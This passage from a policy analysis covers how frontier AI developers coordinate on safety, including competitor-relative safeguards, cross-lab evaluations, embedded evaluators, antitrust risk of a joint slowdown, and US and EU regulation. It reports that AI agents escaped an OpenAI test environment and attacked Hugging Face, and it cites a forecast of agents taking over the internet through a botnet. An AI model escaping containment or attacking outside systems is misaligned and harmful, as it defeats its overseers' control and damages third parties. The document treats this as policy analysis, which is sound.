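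The footnote is the basis of another complaint, about trust. Many people had understood the pledge as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments". He appreciated its honesty, though, and thought that admitting the change now was better than quietly breaking a promise later. A competitor that had believed the pledge would have overestimated how long Anthropic was prepared to wait, and now has less reason to rely on Anthropic's future promises.

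Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can still pause if it wants to, and later that year it delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. It also made it harder to justify going ahead by pointing to rivals. If a comparison with competitors plays a major part in the decision, the chief executive can't approve the Risk Report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. The report must then explain what Anthropic knows about its competitors' models and safeguards, and how that affected the decision.

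### When weaker safeguards leave total risk unchanged

Competitor clauses rest on the idea of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. The baseline can be a world without AI, the company's previous model or, in these clauses, a competitor's model. If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's unguarded model, strict safeguards on an equally capable model do little to stop the terrorist. The developer of the safeguarded model may then ask why it should pay for safeguards that hardly make anyone safer.

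To use this argument properly, a company has to establish that the rival's model has crossed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own wouldn't meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues point out that the frameworks don't explain how companies would establish any of this. Companies are likely to err towards relaxing their safeguards, because they may overrate their own precautions and underrate a competitor's, particularly when they are under pressure to release.

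For deliberate misuse, total risk stays the same only if three further conditions hold. Criminals must know that the rival's unguarded model exists and what it can do. They must also be able to switch to it easily, which may not be the case if they have to run an open model on their own computers. And using both models together must give them no extra help. GovAI thinks the last condition is unlikely to hold, since two models with different strengths may be more useful to an attacker than either one alone.

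The argument is weakest for accidents, such as a chatbot giving harmful health advice, because the number of accidents grows with the number of people exposed. Suppose your company has 40 million users and its safeguards keep such accidents to 1 per million users a year. A rival has 10 million users and, you believe, 5 accidents per million. If you relax your safeguards until your rate is 4 per million, your model will still be safer per user than you believe the rival's is, but it will cause 160 accidents a year instead of 40.

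| Situation | Your accidents | Rival's accidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| You keep your safeguards | 40 × 1 = 40 | 10 × 5 = 50 | 90 |
| You relax them | 40 × 4 = 160 | 10 × 5 = 50 | 210 |
| You relax them, but the rival's true rate was 2 | 40 × 4 = 160 | 10 × 2 = 20 | 180 |
| You relax them and grow to 60 million users | 60 × 4 = 240 | 10 × 5 = 50 | 290 |

Your model is still safer per user than you believe the rival's is, but the total more than doubles. If you misjudged the rival, the true total was only 60 before you acted, so you have tripled it, and your model is now twice as dangerous per user as the rival's, which you used as an excuse. The decision does more harm as you grow. With 60 million users, the total is 290, but it would have been 110 with your original safeguards.

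OpenAI's clause would forbid this change if the company counted accidents across all users, because the overall risk rises. It would be less useful if OpenAI compared only the two models' safeguards.

A model that might escape human control presents a similar problem. GovAI notes that if one such model carries a 1 percent chance of disaster, a second could double that chance. If the two also exchanged code or reinforced each other's harmful behaviour, the total risk would be greater than the sum of their separate risks.

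Even with perfect information, a single defector can lower the standard for every company if each measures itself against the least careful one. Standards can also slip unnoticed through many small relaxations, each defensible on its own. Companies compare their risks with those of available models, including Meta's, so if Meta released a model with light safeguards, others could relax theirs in response. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

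### Testing and criticising competitors

To rely less on guesswork, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's publicly released models in the summer of 2025, and they published the results that August. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards on its models so the other could complete its tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

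OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards). On tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic judged o3 at least as well behaved overall as its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely to cooperate with simulated misuse, including requests about weapons and drugs.

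Each company reported something unflattering about its own models as well as its rival's, which makes the results more credible. The exchange also revealed differences that a reader of the two frameworks could not have predicted. But the companies tested only how released models behaved, and did not examine each other's security, unreleased models or decisions about when to release. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 and was already replacing the models that had been tested.

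In July 2025, researchers at rival developers criticized xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a system card. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called the company's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". He said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the missing documentation reckless but conceded that other developers' practices had problems too. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he did not include the results, so outsiders could not judge the tests. xAI published a model card in August.

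Anyone could confirm the critics' claim that the card was missing, but the critics could not know whether xAI had done the tests without disclosing them. xAI published the card a month later, which doesn't prove that the criticism prompted it, since xAI may have been preparing one anyway.

Companies have also compared themselves with competitors in ways that outsiders cannot check. The day after OpenAI announced in August 2026 a pause in some of its work, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its own guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that may require such a pause. Axios also noted that every major developer, including Anthropic, had recently reported cyber incidents. When Anthropic later delayed its training, it told TechCrunch that the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Both of Anthropic's statements may be true,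 but a competitor would need access to its internal records to confirm them.

Some developers distrust their competitors' motives more than their safeguards. Aidan Gomez of Cohere argued in September 2026 that the leading developers' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead by letting them set everyone else's rules, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Cohere is smaller than those companies and has a commercial interest in resisting rules that they write. Gomez could still be right, since a company can take genuine precautions and still favour rules that its competitors can't afford. But Cohere's interest means that better evidence about the leaders' safeguards wouldn't necessarily satisfy him.

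### Outsiders inside the company

In the September 2026 essay calling for slower development, Dario Amodei also proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside a developer with access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to the idea. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company intended to place third-party evaluators in its development teams to watch for safety problems.

Ordinary outside testers get a model for a few weeks and examine what it does. An embedded evaluator could also see how the company handles unreleased models. Such an evaluator could have noticed that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that reached Hugging Face. They could also learn whether the company had run tests it never reported, whether staff had raised objections, and whether a safeguard described in a system card was switched on.

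Access to internal code would also help evaluators check developers' measurements of their models. In its proposal for common limits, OpenAI suggested comparing models by perplexity (how well a model predicts the next part of a text) alongside other evaluations. It published its own models' progress, but outsiders can't check the scores because they come from internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. An embedded evaluator could confirm that a company had calculated its score honestly, but this would not make two companies' scores comparable.

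Competitors would benefit only from what the evaluators were free to publish. Anthropic's existing rules for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports are one way to set those limits. Anthropic gives reviewers a nearly complete version of the report and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They may not reveal confidential details such as a model's size, design or cost, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. Under these rules, a competitor could learn that a respected outsider found the safeguards adequate without learning how to build the model. This arrangement would also avoid some of the antitrust problems that can arise when companies exchange information directly.

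These reviews are not yet routine. Anthropic must commission one only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need, or when the Trust asks for one. The policy also provides for a third party to check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were safe.

The evaluators would have to be both independent and well informed. Anthropic's policy says its reviewers should have no financial interest in the company and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation. It also says no well-established organisations do this kind of review. An evaluator who worked with two developers could compare their safeguards directly, which no competitor can do, but would also have to keep both clients happy and protect both companies'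 secrets.

The number of companies that evaluators can examine matters most for Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors, which requires strong evidence about all of them. Evaluators at OpenAI and Google DeepMind could supply that evidence for those two companies. If a third, equally advanced company gave evaluators no access, the requirement would not be met, even if its safeguards were excellent.

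## How accidents, the threat of law and antitrust risk change companies' positions

A developer that can't check its rivals' precautions may still change its mind about a shared standard if an accident alarms its executives or a legislature threatens to impose a stricter one. But antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, can make acting on the new view risky.

### Accidents

In the two-company game, an accident raises k, the penalty executives expect for cutting corners. It can also make each company more confident that the other will be careful, since both saw the accident. The effect of an accident that does little damage is harder to predict. People may take it as a warning, or as evidence that existing precautions are good enough, as NASA's engineers did with the shuttle's eroded seals.

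The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did little damage, but several of the leading developers treated it as a warning:

- **July:** About 1,200 AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.
- **30 July:** The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Dario Amodei, had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development deliberately.
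- **26 August:** METR published its investigation of the attack.
- **12 September:** Amodei published his essay calling for slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the proposal within hours, as Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, noted.
- **15 September:** OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.
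- **29 September:** Six companies signed the White House Accord.
- **30 November:** Amodei published a second essay, with principles for legislation.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had become much better since about the summer at helping to build its successors, so progress could outrun people's ability to control it. Second, he thought that a more capable group of agents behaving as badly as those in July could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

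He proposed three steps. Each developer would admit embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Developers would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

Amodei thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time could not act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant extent. In his view, studying them to learn about those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Tens of thousands of people signed the Future of Life Institute's call that year for a six-month pause in training, but no developer paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

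| Company | Before the July incident | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed California's SB 1047 and wanted federal law to override state AI laws | Paused some training, said that AI development might need pacing, and promised to admit embedded evaluators |
| Anthropic | Said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did so | Called for the industry to slow down, admitted embedded evaluators and delayed training its next model |
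| Google | Opposed SB 1047 and wanted federal law to override state AI laws | Hassabis backed closer coordination on safety, and the company joined talks with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Meta | Opposed SB 1047 and wanted federal law to override state AI laws | Mark Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination, but signed the Accord |
| Nvidia | Signed the 2023 White House commitments and later joined the Seoul commitments | Signed the Accord |

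OpenAI, whose models had caused the attack, changed its position the most. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described OpenAI's Sam Altman as a leading proponent of acceleration. He called the attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare.

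The incident changed Anthropic's position less. In June, a month earlier, the company had already said that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. That same month, Amodei proposed regulating frontier models somewhat like aircraft, with mandatory outside tests and government power to block a release, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026). After July, he went further and called for an actual slowdown.

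Google's change is harder to judge, because a company can oppose a state law and support coordination between developers without contradicting itself. Meta and Nvidia have shown the least sign that the incident changed their positions. Reports of the September endorsements don't mention Zuckerberg or Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the Accord that both companies signed does not limit the pace of development. Nvidia also sells the chips that developers train their models on, so a slowdown could reduce its sales.

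Critics doubt that the accident explains the new positions. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it. Chinese state media called the proposal a response to Chinese competition. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objected that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards for the test, and that Amodei didn't explain how he got from that incident to a botnet within a year.

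These objections weaken Amodei's forecast more than they weaken the evidence that the incident mattered. OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason to pause its own training in July. Anthropic's later delay of at least six weeks also went against its commercial interests, though Amodei said the reason was to improve the next model's security and alignment, and the company has denied any link to a particular incident. The endorsements of 12 September are much weaker evidence, since an executive risks almost nothing by agreeing with an essay.

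An accident can also influence a company through its staff. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" were employees, and frontier developers compete hard to hire and keep such people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is Anthropic's own account of its influence. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice only to fit in.

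### The threat of law

A company may support a mild rule because it fears a strict one, if it thinks the strict one is likely enough to pass. Suppose the mild rule would cost it 2 and the strict rule 10. If legislators have a 40 percent chance of passing the strict rule when there is no mild one, the company's expected loss is 4. If a mild rule would cut that chance to 10 percent, the expected loss falls to 2.8 (a 90 percent chance of losing 2 and a 10 percent chance of losing 10), so the company should support it. But if the chance of a strict rule were only 15 percent without a mild one, the expected loss would be 1.5, less than the mild rule alone would cost, and the company should oppose both.

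Two California bills offer a rough test of how the threat of law changes companies' positions. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have imposed safety requirements on the largest models, including outside evaluations and incident reports, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. The Future of Life Institute tracked what the companies said, through November 2025, about both bills, New York's RAISE Act and federal preemption, in which national law displaces state law.

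| Developer | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | Federal preemption (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Won changes, then gave cautious support | Endorsed | None recorded | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public stance | None recorded | Supported |
| Google | Opposed | Industry group opposed | Industry groups opposed | Supported |
| Meta | Opposed | No public stance | Affiliated groups opposed | Supported |
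| xAI | Musk supported | No public stance | No public stance | No public stance |

OpenAI and Meta openly fought the stricter bill but took no public position on the milder one, SB 53. This fits the theory, but their silence doesn't mean they accepted it. OpenAI wrote to Newsom urging California to align its rules with federal and global ones instead of adding its own, and argued that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. The companies may also have objected less to SB 53 because they already published much of what it required, or because they hoped Congress would override it.

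Trade groups did much of the public lobbying. Tech:NYC, which Meta co-founded, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, to which Meta belongs, both opposed the RAISE Act. The Future of Life Institute also links both groups to Google. A group's opposition doesn't prove that every member agreed with it, and members can benefit from it without publicly opposing the bill themselves. AI Safety Newsletter's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC* reported that technology companies have also put money into elections.

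Anthropic objected to parts of SB 1047 and won changes that softened key provisions. Amodei then told the governor that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". The next year, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, saying that it would prefer a federal framework but that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for one. It had also lobbied against a federal attempt to override state AI laws. These positions are compatible if Anthropic wants federal rules but wants to keep state rules until it gets them. Mowshowitz similarly reads Amodei's second essay as opposing broad preemption and treating the proposed federal rules as a minimum.

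Signing the EU Code brings a more definite legal benefit. It gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act, and Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to take commitments made in a code of practice into account when it sets a fine.

The theory works less well for 2026, because Anthropic is now asking for stricter law than legislators have passed. In his second essay, Amodei proposes requiring developers to assess a model's risks before they train it or use it internally, and letting the government block training as well as release. He also wants a speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI. Altman has been less specific, but said in September that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements.

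A company may want a strict rule if the rule hurts its competitors more. Il Foglio makes this case against embedded evaluators, arguing that Anthropic's voluntary commitment gives it a competitive advantage only if the government forces its rivals to make the same one. The newspaper compares this to what the economist Bruce Yandle called "Bootleggers and Baptists", in which Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol for moral reasons and bootleggers supported them because they sold it illegally. Il Foglio says Anthropic plays both roles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the economist George Stigler's similar argument that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

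A company might ask for a safety rule that also binds its rivals because it wants to harm them, or only because it doesn't want to bear the cost of a precaution alone. The request is the same in both cases, so it can't reveal the motive. The details of the rule are better evidence, especially whether it burdens small companies that are trying to catch up.

In a post on X archived by The Code, a writer speaking for Anthropic says the company tries to propose rules that slow frontier developers and favour smaller ones. The writer cites SB 53, which exempts companies below a threshold of $500 million, and says Anthropic would apply pacing to the very best models and leave companies that are catching up unconstrained. A company trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to propose such a rule. However, the exemptions matter less to a company that expects to grow past the threshold soon, and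 a limit on every company near the frontier could preserve their current ranking.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, which means a company cannot defend the agreement by showing good reasons or good effects. Agreements between competitors to limit output usually fall into this category.

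An agreement to slow AI development could easily look like an antitrust violation. If three developers promise not to train models above a certain size until safety research catches up, they have agreed to supply less of a product than they otherwise might. The law firm Holland & Knight advises that courts would treat companies quite differently if they invested in safety research together but set their own development schedules.

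Even under the rule of reason, safety may not be an acceptable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead, a researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks frontier AI might get more sympathetic treatment because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. But he expects few company lawyers to recommend testing this in court. A defendant that loses may have to pay three times the damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to.

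Felstead uses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the legal risk depends on an agreement's design. Under the proposal, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause work on it and notify the other developers, who would pause work on similar models until the danger is under control.

- If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but nobody can count on the others.
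- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output.
- If the developers sign a formal agreement with each other, a court could find it illegal per se.

In an assurance game, developers cooperate if they trust their rivals to do the same. Commitments, notices, inspections and penalties for defectors build that trust, but they also create antitrust risk because they help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

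Sharing safety tests carries less antitrust risk, since it doesn't in itself limit what anyone sells. But it can still reveal how capable an unreleased model is and when it might launch, information that competitors could use to coordinate their products. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their 2025 exchange to models they had already released because they feared scrutiny from regulators. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that such fears can discourage companies even from collaboration that a court would allow.

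### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei asked for help with antitrust risk in his September essay. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes his view that the government need not join the developers' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied two days later that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation". Lehane also said the three companies could work together on safety without a waiver, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

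The two companies may have been talking about different things. Developers can probably write common testing methods without an antitrust waiver, but a joint limit on the pace of development is much closer to a restriction on output. A waiver from Washington would still leave the companies exposed to antitrust action abroad. Constantin (2026) observed in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that they had nobody to ask for a waiver in Europe.

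On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, so that customers get less for their money. They want to represent everyone in the United States who has bought an individual subscription to these services since 12 September. They seek triple damages and a court order banning joint limits on development speed, computing power or release dates. Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs don't object to safety measures that companies take independently.

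The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' endorsements as the acceptance. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

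The endorsements alone are weak evidence of an agreement, because executives can support an industry slowdown without promising one another to slow down. Altman's most specific promise was to admit outside evaluators, which doesn't restrict any company's output. Lehane's confirmation that the companies had been in talks for weeks helps the plaintiffs more, but they would still need evidence that the talks covered the pace of development and produced a commitment. No court had ruled on the claims when Arab48 described the case that month.

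All four defendants signed the White House Accord eleven days after the plaintiffs filed suit. The Accord may make federal officials less likely to object when the signatories meet to set safety standards, since the president's name is on it. Its controls and audits are also easier to defend than a limit on pace. But the Accord is voluntary, so a company could not argue that the law required it to cooperate, and private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can sue without the White House's permission. Regular meetings between competitors could also give these plaintiffs more evidence.

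### Safer legal routes and the case against them

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a statute requiring every frontier developer to stop at specified capability thresholds. Companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. He considers this the least likely solution in the near term, and proposes several narrower ones:

- **Amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act.** Qualifying research ventures already get the rule of reason and face only actual damages, but the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could allow restrictions that respond to a specific danger, if they are transparent, temporary and open to review.
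- **Copy the exemption for cybersecurity.** Under a law of 2015, companies can share information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law. A similar exemption could cover dangers from frontier models, though it would not by itself authorise a slowdown.
- **Issue new guidelines.** The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. New ones could explain when the agencies would apply the rule of reason to a joint pause.
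- **Request a business review.** Developers can describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for its view before they start.

The last two would reduce the fear of federal enforcement but would not stop a private lawsuit like *Buist*. Holland & Knight also finds that existing law offers only partial protection and that new legislation may be needed.

Opponents worry that the companies would use a safety exemption to protect themselves from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a different structure for safety talks. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI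 Cartel* argues that only established companies could afford to comply with the rules Amodei wants. It also questions the evaluators' independence, reporting that Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

The *Buist* plaintiffs accept that AI may need to slow down for safety. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes their complaint that a joint slowdown "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". If companies all follow the same limit instead of each deciding for itself, customers can't leave a slow company for a faster one, and a company sued for carelessness can defend a poor decision by pointing to its rivals.

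This is a good argument against letting companies set limits in private, but individual accountability protects some people better than others. A subscriber who dislikes slow progress can cancel, but somebody harmed by a rival's model can't do that and may never find out which developer was responsible. The plaintiffs' remedy would also leave each company free to slow down alone, but the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" said competition made that difficult. Felstead doesn't want a general exemption either, and would limit any protection to narrow safety measures, with conditions that stop companies from using it to cover ordinary collusion.

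## Why governments adopt, delay or reject common standards

A statute that bound every frontier developer would avoid most of the antitrust problem, but only a government can pass one. Four considerations explain much of what governments have done so far:

- **Control over their own rules.** A government that adopts a common standard gives up some of its freedom to write different rules, or to have none.
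- **Advantage for domestic industry.** A standard may slow a country's own developers, or help them if they already meet it and foreign rivals don't.
- **Doubt that other states will comply.** A government that enforces a rule puts its companies at a disadvantage if other states sign the same rule and ignore it. This is the assurance game again, with countries in place of companies.
- **Lack of staff who can test frontier models.** A government can't enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities unless somebody it trusts can measure them.

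A government may act on several of these at once, and the reason it gives in public may not be the main one.

### The order that Trump called off

In May 2026, the White House planned an executive order under which AI companies would voluntarily give the government early access to their most advanced models. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) reported that one draft allowed up to 90 days for the review, while some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days. The EU Code's period of 20 business days falls between the two.

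The administration had become more interested in testing after Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because of its ability to find security flaws. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell urgently called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about the model.

Trump called off the signing of an AI executive order on 21 May, a few hours before the ceremony. He said the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump calls off AI executive order* (2026).

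The draft was milder than his explanation suggests. In *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, Görgen (2026) points out that it expressly ruled out any mandatory licence or permit. But a developer that agreed to the voluntary review and waited 90 days could still lose customers to one that stayed out. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had begun to worry that officials might one day make the review mandatory. He reportedly told the president that morning that the order would hurt the United States in its race with China.

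The draft also reflected the government's growing confidence in its own testers. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* quotes a former federal official who said agencies used to need "a lot of hand holding" from companies when they examined a model, but now felt ready to test one themselves. Under the draft, the National Security Agency would have run classified evaluations, but Görgen cites reports that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department were fighting over who should control this work.

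Trump had signed an executive order on AI by 3 June, when experts discussed it in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (2026). By July, officials were building on the order in talks with developers about voluntary standards for releasing advanced models (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). The May decision was therefore more a delay than a final rejection of standards.

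### The standards body that stalled

The administration next considered a more permanent arrangement. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* described a draft order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for the companies that make the most advanced models. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) described it as a public-private body that would have supervised model releases. By late August, progress had reportedly stopped.

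A later account blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026) cites reporting that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. Congress was also moving slowly ahead of the November elections.

Waiting for companies to agree spares the government from choosing between those that want rules and those that don't. But it gives companies that oppose rules a reason to withhold their agreement. The White House partly avoided this problem by asking three companies that were already working together, though a standard they wrote would not automatically bind Meta.

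Some people planning the three companies' standards body doubted that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had enough resources to do all the increasingly complex testing that frontier models need. They wanted the new body to add tests, but had not settled how it would divide the work with the government.

Trump took a harder line at the UN General Assembly on 22 September, saying that the United States rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026). A week later he signed the White House Accord. The two positions are consistent if he objects mainly to foreign control and legal duties, since the Accord involves neither.

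Bessent told CNBC that the company's managers, rather than a group of AI agents, were responsible for the Hugging Face attack, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*. If bad management caused the attack, stronger controls inside each company are an obvious remedy, and the Accord calls for them. But internal controls would not reassure a foreign government that cannot inspect them.

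### Washington and the states

While the White House negotiated voluntary arrangements, three states adopted binding rules for large developers:

- **California's SB 53** requires them to publish and follow a frontier safety framework, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report serious dangers.
- **New York's RAISE Act**, which takes effect in January 2027, requires them to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.
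- **Illinois's SB 315**, like the other two laws, requires them to publish a risk summary with each new frontier model.

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, Trump signed an executive order in which he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to propose a federal law overriding many of them. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so overriding one requires an act of Congress or a court ruling that it conflicts with federal law.

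Supporters of preemption argue that developers sell the same model in every state and shouldn't have to follow fifty sets of rules. They say a single federal standard would be cheaper to follow, and also better informed because the federal government has classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that state regulators lack.

The argument depends on what the federal standard contains. A federal law with mandatory testing could be stricter than all three state laws, while one that overrode them and relied on voluntary commitments would leave developers with fewer legal duties. The state laws also have much in common already. New York's governor negotiated changes that brought the RAISE Act closer to California's SB 53, and a developer that prepares a risk summary for California has done much of the work needed to comply with the other two laws.

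Control matters to both sides of this dispute. The administration doesn't want either the UN or California to set rules for American companies. The states acted before Congress had set a standard and would lose influence if it set one. They also need fairly few technical staff to enforce their laws, because developers write the frameworks and assessments themselves. A state can check whether a company has published a document on time without being able to test the model it describes.

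### What Europe enforces and what it delays

The EU has gone further than the American states by giving a regulator the power to examine AI models. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. It can request documents and information from providers and fine those that refuse or give misleading answers.

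If the documents don't show whether a provider has complied, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can then require the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The power to request information is likely to matter most at first, because a request takes far fewer resources than a technical evaluation and the information provided can show whether an evaluation is needed.

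The EU has moved more slowly on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. Most of the duties covering these systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

When the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies needed were late and that many member states had not yet appointed supervisory authorities. Without the standards, a company could be bound by a duty but have no recognised way to show it had complied. The Commission also wanted to reduce the cost of EU rules for European businesses.

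Lack of readiness and concern for domestic businesses are both plausible reasons for the delay. Either alone could explain the timetable, so the delay doesn't show which mattered more. Providers of general-purpose models already had a code of practice to follow. They are also relatively few, and many are American. The high-risk duties affect far more European companies, so enforcing them early would have cost domestic industry more.

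### Which declarations governments sign

The largest AI powers have refused most international declarations, even though these usually create no legal duties and so should be easier to accept. Four declarations since 2025 show how five governments' choices differ.

| Government | Paris summit declaration (February 2025) | Military AI declaration (February 2026) | Call for Control (September 2026) | Paris Call (November 2026) |
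|---|---|---|---|---|
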